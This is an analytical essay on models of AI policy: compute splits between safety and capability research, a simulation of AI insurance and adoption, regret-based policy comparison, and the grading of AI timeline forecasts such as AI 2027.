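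This gap matters for models in which a delay deprives customers of valuable services. If 2.8 times as much coding produces 1.3 times as many releases, releases rise roughly with the fourth root of activity. Gan's baseline uses a square root for the value of services. A fourth root would favour taking compute for safety from capability research. The comparison is loose, because coding activity isn't compute and the 180 percent increase in coding is the largest effect the study found. But a modeller who measured value by activity would overstate what customers lose from a slowdown.

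Danger may depend more on how deeply AI is used than on how many people use it. A firm whose AI agents can change records and send payments faces failures that a firm using a chatbot to write marketing copy does not. This also matters for simulation models in which regulators learn about harms from use, because regulators may learn little about how agents fail from a million shallow users.

### Could customers use the compute that research frees?

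Gan's answer to how safety research should be funded depends on whether customers could use extra compute once a lab finishes its research. At the switching point, customers' share of compute would have to rise immediately from 35.2 to 63.5 percent, so they would need a use for 1.8 times as much compute.

Anthropic's prospectus gives some reason to think they would have one. The company says that demand exceeded supply and, according to Tom's Hardware, that it buys short-term compute at a higher price when demand exceeds its capacity. It wouldn't pay extra if it had idle chips that could serve customers. But these statements describe a lab with too little compute, and they don't show how much more its customers would buy.

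Demand also grew more slowly later in the year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, so it grew 147 percent and then 45 percent. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, or grows 41 percent a quarter. If customers' need for compute grew in line with revenue and supply met it exactly at the start, growth at the second-quarter rate would create a use for the extra compute within about three months. At the third-quarter rate it would take six years, because demand would grow only slightly faster than supply. Revenue is a poor measure of compute, since prices and efficiency change too, but the calculation shows how quickly the answer could reverse.

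The reason for the slowdown matters as much as its size. If Anthropic ran short of chips in the third quarter, customers could use whatever compute research freed up. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, in which case much of that compute would sit idle. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Demand would then depend on research, so a lab that slowed its research alone would lose customers just as it gained compute to serve them. A rule that slowed every lab equally would leave their relative quality unchanged.

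More efficient models make the extra compute harder to use up. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If cost reflects compute and the savings are as large on ordinary tasks, customers would have to run more than five times as many tasks to use 1.8 times the compute. They might do so if prices fell, since they could then use agents for work that isn't worth paying for at today's prices.

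Gan's model has no prices or contracts, and both would affect where the freed compute goes. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Under several of them, Anthropic owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. Such a lab would have a strong reason to cut prices until customers took the spare capacity. But from early 2027, Anthropic will be able to cancel one of the largest deals, with SpaceXAI, at 90 days' notice. A slower lab might return those chips, and a rival could then rent them for capability research.

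### A simulation of insurance and AI adoption

Adoption curves describe how AI use grows but not how it would respond to a new policy. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulates one possible change, in which firms can insure against losses caused by the AI they use.

The simulated economy has 300 firms in 11 sectors, four AI vendors, four private insurers and a backstop that covers some firms the private insurers turn down. Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, decides for each firm whether to adopt AI, renew a contract or buy insurance, and it also negotiates the terms. Fixed formulas set the initial insurance quotes and the payouts.

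A run covers 300 days in 100 rounds. In each round, a firm without AI sees three of the vendors, its own finances and what neighbouring firms have done. The language model scores adoption, and the firm adopts only if the score clears a threshold. AI then raises the firm's income but sometimes causes a loss. To generate realistic losses, Yuan and colleagues had an AI agent do 68,058 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, while a program checked the results for mistakes. They then used a formula to convert the mistakes into sums of money. Insurers pay valid claims immediately, before the simulation checks whether a firm has run out of cash and gone bankrupt.

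Yuan and colleagues ran three matched pairs of simulations. Both runs in a pair had the same firms and task results, but insurance was available in only one.

| Average at day 300 | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75.0% | 84.4% |
| Bankrupt firms | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Total capital (start = 100) | 101.85 | 103.86 |

Insurance mainly led firms to adopt AI sooner. The gap in AI use averaged 28.5 percentage points over the run but had shrunk to 9.4 by the end. Firms paid $7.8 million in premiums and received $4.7 million in claims, so as a group they lost money on the insurance. Total capital includes the capital of insurers and vendors, so these payments cancel out. The gain in capital must come from firms using AI more and staying in business.

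Yuan and colleagues checked whether the simulation behaved like real markets. Adoption followed an S-curve much more closely than a straight line, digital firms adopted earlier, and large firms usually used AI more than small ones. Firms also responded to their neighbours and mostly kept the same vendor when they renewed.

These checks are weaker than they look. The adoption threshold is designed to fall over time. For most firms, two terms that depend only on the date fall by a total of about 0.2 during the run, on a scale from 0 to 1, so more firms would clear the threshold later even if nothing else changed. Other checks confirm only that the program worked as written, for example that firms saw three vendors, not four. None tests whether the simulation predicts the size or speed of adoption in a real market. Simulated adoption rose from zero to about 80 percent in 300 days, while the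 share of American businesses using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points over a slightly longer period.

Part of the insurance effect is also built into the model. When insurance isn't available, the threshold formula gives a firm's neighbours 20 percent less weight as evidence that AI works. Available insurance also lowers the threshold slightly. Firms in the runs with insurance therefore adopt AI more readily even before an insurer has paid a claim.

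The results also depend on the language model. When Yuan and colleagues replaced it with explicit rules and kept insurance available, 75.8 percent of firms ended up using AI and an average of 4.67 went bankrupt. Those figures are almost the same as the language model's results without insurance. Only 41 percent of the rule-following firms had insurance at the end, compared with 82 percent of those run by the language model. Yuan and colleagues don't report a rule-based run without insurance, so it is unclear whether insurance helped the rule-following firms.

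In 14 further comparisons, each with one setting changed, insurance still raised final adoption by 3.9 to 12.6 points and never increased bankruptcies. All 14 used the same random seed and language model.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out some of the hardest problems in insurance. In their simulation, firms don't become careless once they are insured, and firms with risks the insurer can't see aren't more likely to seek cover. The simulation also leaves out faults in a vendor's model that hit all of its customers at once, which could produce more claims in a day than insurers had expected in a year.

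## How the models are checked

Several of the checks on Yuan and colleagues' insurance simulation confirmed only that the program worked as written. A modeller can check whether the code solves the stated equations, whether the model reproduces its targets, whether the results hold under different assumptions, and whether the model predicts data not used to build it. A model can pass one check and fail another, because code can correctly solve equations that are themselves wrong.

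| Kind of model | Code | Targets | Changed assumptions | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback simulation (AI Safety Camp) | Team revisited the logic after implausible results | No numerical targets | No analysis | No test |
| One regulated lab (Gan) | Separate methods agree | Match by construction | Many variations, some of which reverse the result | No test |
| Timing (Bostrom, Qi) | An apparent error in each | None | Bostrom varied many inputs | No test |
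| Competition (Gan, Jensen and colleagues) | Jensen and colleagues solved many cases without proofs | Gan fitted an assumed race | Many variations | No test |
| Many agents (Han and colleagues) | A later simulation reproduced the results | None originally | Networks and group size change the results | Poor fit to an experiment with people |

Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code for his allocation model, and checked the output himself. He also recalculated the cumulative hazards with separate numerical methods, and the results agreed to within 0.000002. It is less certain that his search found the best possible policies. For policies with twelve stages, he started the search from three points, and at least two led to the same policy.

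Mistakes outside a model's equations can matter as much as mistakes in them. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. An accompanying graph of the length of coding tasks AIs could complete contained an error. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that real progress on this measure was 66 percent as fast as the published graph showed, but 104 percent as fast as the underlying model implied. The error could therefore make a forecast that closely matched the data look about 50 percent too fast.

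### Why a match may prove nothing

Gan scaled the hazard until his full-speed path carried a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The same equations would fit 5 percent or 95 percent just as well, so the fit is not evidence that 75 percent is correct. His racing model has four adjustable numbers and four targets (18 months, 75 percent, 40 percent and a 50 percent research share), which nearly guarantees a match.

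A failed fit can be more informative than a successful one. In Gan's racing model, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed race if a safety regime would still leave a risk above about 49 percent, or if state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the full-speed total. In either case, the judgments behind the fit can't all hold in this model, but the failure doesn't show which one is wrong.

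Checking a model against data is better than checking it against a judgment, but the data may still not be enough to tell which model is right. The adoption curves in the previous section all passed through the same Census figures, yet their forecasts of when 40 percent of firms would use AI ranged from 17 months to never.

Gan's four papers on ceilings, compute, racing labs and international agreements share one takeoff model and one worked example. If the 75 percent figure is too high, or safety knowledge fades faster than he assumes, the error affects all four, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between four separately built models. Models with different equations provide a better comparison. Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan all find that competition increases danger, though all three assume that going faster reduces safety.

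### Comparing policies across many worlds

Sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to see how much the results change. Modellers often change one input at a time, which can miss the effects of changing several together. In Gan's model, tripling the productivity of safety research or letting half of early safety knowledge fade barely changes the best time to start a 12-month pause, but doing both moves it to month 9.

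Robust decision making, a method that researchers at RAND developed, starts from the policies instead of the inputs. An analyst runs each policy through many plausible worlds, without having to decide which is most likely, and looks for those in which the policy fails badly. The analyst then revises the policy or chooses one whose failures are easier to accept.

This approach suits a field where people disagree about the basic facts. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the model's developers respond to a critic's advice to look for "plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty" by arguing that an imperfect model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. The two positions are compatible, because a model that forecasts poorly can still generate scenarios for testing a plan.

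One way to compare policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given world than the best policy available there. The table uses results from Gan's paper on risk ceilings, in which compute floors and a monthly ceiling each cause 12 months of delay. The numbers are percentage points of catastrophe probability.

| World | Fall in risk: floors | Fall in risk: ceiling | Regret: floors | Regret: ceiling |
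|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research stays equally productive | 59 | 11 | 0 | 48 |
| It becomes three times as productive | 63 | 65 | 2 | 0 |
| It speeds up as total compute grows | 71 | 74 | 3 | 0 |
| Largest regret | | | 3 | 48 |

The ceiling is slightly better in two of the three worlds but far worse in the third. Floors have the smallest maximum regret. A regulator who planned for a single best guess, such as a tripling of productivity, would choose the ceiling to gain 2 points and risk losing 48. The ceiling would do better on average only if the regulator gave constant productivity less than about a 5 percent chance.

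A weakness of minimising the largest regret is that the answer depends on the list of worlds. Without the first row, the answer would be the ceiling. The method also gives an absurd world as much influence as a likely one, so whoever draws up the list can decide the result.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments prepare for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and decide in advance what evidence would make them reassess. Their examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for August 2026 is below half, but "led by Claude" and "substantially automated" may not mean the same thing. A government would need to settle the definition before the figure approached half.

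### A rule chosen before the facts are known

Gan uses the same method for the choice described earlier, in which a regulator fixes one split of compute before knowing which of 13 versions of safety research is true. He tests 11,804 splits, spaced half a percentage point apart, and keeps only those that meet the service budget and the deadline in every version.

If customers can use all the compute that a finished lab frees, the chosen split gives 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and 35.5 percent to customers. The table shows the risk of catastrophe in six of the 13 versions.

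| Version of safety research | Full speed | Chosen split | Best split if the regulator knew | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0 |
| Half of early knowledge fades | 87.4% | 77.1% | 77.1% | 0 |
| Speeds up as total compute grows | 59.2% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 0 |
| Also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 53.2% | 5.4 points |
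| Speeds up and also advances capability | 59.2% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 5.9 points |

In the first four versions, knowing how well safety research works wouldn't change the decision. Its effectiveness doesn't affect when the lab finishes or how much service customers lose, so the same splits are feasible in each version. The best choice is always to use the whole service budget for safety.

In the last two versions, each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would. This spillover lets a regulator who knows about it fit more safety research within the budget. A regulator who doesn't know about it can't do this, because without spillover the larger safety share would exceed the budget.

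This exception matters because safety research often advances capability, as Hendrycks and Mazeika's examples show. A regulator should therefore investigate spillover before committing to a rule.

The pattern holds when Gan varies other inputs. Across 12 variations, regret without spillover is at most 1.13 points, while regret from spillover is between 7.2 and 10.7 points. If customers can't use the freed compute, the chosen split cuts capability research to 41 percent and the largest regret is 4.86 points. A regulator who took the compute only from customers would face a regret of up to 8.92 points.

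All 13 versions share the same hazard curve and the same assumption about how customers value services, so the small regret doesn't show that errors in either would matter little. In every version, safety research is also at least a quarter as productive as in the baseline. If customers can't use freed compute, the better source of funding changes only when that productivity falls below about 14 percent of its baseline level, which the exercise doesn't test.

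Measuring regret in probabilities also hides large differences when the danger is extreme. In the version where the full hazard continues after the takeoff period, the chosen split lowers the risk by less than one point, from 99.98 to 99.25 percent, but it lowers cumulative hazard by about 3.6, seven times as much as in the baseline. Gan notes that measuring regret by hazard could rank the splits differently in such cases.

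### Forecasts against events

Policy models mostly compare options rather than make forecasts, so they are hard to test against events. Sarma and colleagues find that AI forecasting as a whole lacks forecasts with known outcomes to learn from and independent tests of its influential models. The AI Futures Project is a partial exception, because it publishes dated forecasts and grades some of them itself.

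In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that quantitative progress during 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. A preliminary update with data to July raised this to about 75 percent. Some predictions were much more accurate than others. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, against a predicted 85.

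The grade also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58 to 66 percent, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the grouped figures more reliable. At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 would become 32 months, moving the start of the takeoff to late 2027.

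By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had slightly shortened their forecasts and felt somewhat more confident in them (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They had added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. Their original method relied on the length of tasks AIs could complete, but it was unclear what length, if any, would correspond to full automation of coding.

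Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this below 4 percent. The speed-up was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, although in February the project had judged AI's contribution to software research to be behind schedule.

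All the forecasters involved now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. To revise the model, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median date of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Because the forecasters selected futures to match METR's estimate, they can no longer use it to test the model. They also haven't established why the original model was wrong.

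Outsiders can't properly check the evidence behind the revision. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important data as proprietary. The finding surprised other forecasters too. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

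One of the simpler extrapolations relies on employees' reports of how much AI helps them. Such reports can be badly wrong. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers believed that early 2025 AI tools had made them 20 percent faster, when the tools had slowed them by 19 percent.

However, Naam finds slower progress in data on real work inside OpenAI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of task AI could complete there with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's benchmark implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress also rests on scores from well-specified tests, so it may overstate progress on messier work. The two findings concern different companies and measures, so both could be correct.

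The November revision matters for Gan's models, which took their 18-month takeoff period from the same forecasters. Lifland and colleagues now put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. If it does, and AI hasn't yet fully automated coding, the takeoff period would be less than 14 months. Gan's racing model can't reproduce its assumed race when the period is shorter than about 13 months.

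Other forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting) underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, also concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

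Respondents to one survey erred in the other direction. They expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* cautions against drawing strong conclusions from this one overestimate, which might be due to chance.

This record is a reason to include fast progress among the scenarios in which a policy must work. These forecasts all concern what AI can do or how widely people buy it, so the record is not evidence about the hazard. A group that correctly predicted the pace of progress could still be wrong about the 75 percent figure.

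### When a rule changes behaviour

Even a relation that fits past data well may stop holding once a regulator relies on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in 1976. People adapt to a new policy, so an analyst can't assume they will behave as they did under the old one.

Anthropic's estimate that 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety, for example, relies on labels that staff applied when no legal limit depended on them. Suppose a regulator requires 25 percent of total compute for safety and 70 percent for customers. If a lab fills half of the 20 extra percentage points for safety with relabelled capability research, its true capability share is 15 percent instead of 5. By Gan's growth equation, the lab finishes in about 25 months instead of 33, which halves the delay. Requiring labs to publish their safety work, as the AI Futures Project proposes,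 would make such relabelling harder.

Gan's allocation model rules out such responses because the lab has no goals of its own and carries out whatever split the regulator sets. His racing model includes one such response: when safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, labs speed up and lose about a quarter of the benefit. A model fitted to a single lab that always follows the regulator would leave out that loss.

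Labs might also respond before a rule takes effect. If a lab learns at the start of the takeoff period that a 12-month pause will begin in six months, it could raise its research share from 50 to 80 percent until then. By the same equation, this would put the lab about 1.3 months ahead of its usual path, offsetting only a small part of the pause.

A rule could also change the amount of compute. Gan assumes it doesn't, because labs buy most compute under multi-year commitments and every policy he compares finishes within 30 months. This assumption is reasonable for chips a lab has already committed to pay for, but less safe for contracts like Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, which Anthropic will soon be able to cancel at 90 days' notice.

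Forecasts can also change behaviour. Lifland and colleagues published their 2027 forecast partly to argue for an industry-wide pause. If labs do pause and a superhuman AI researcher arrives years later than predicted, the delay won't show that the forecast was wrong, because the forecast assumed no deliberate slowdown.

Gan would need data on research compute, customers' use and idle capacity, capability progress, and how much particular safety work reduces assessed hazard to test his predictions. Regulators could start collecting these data before announcing a rule, so they could later see which relationships had changed. Labs hold most of the data, and a lab that expects a rule based on them has a reason to report them selectively.
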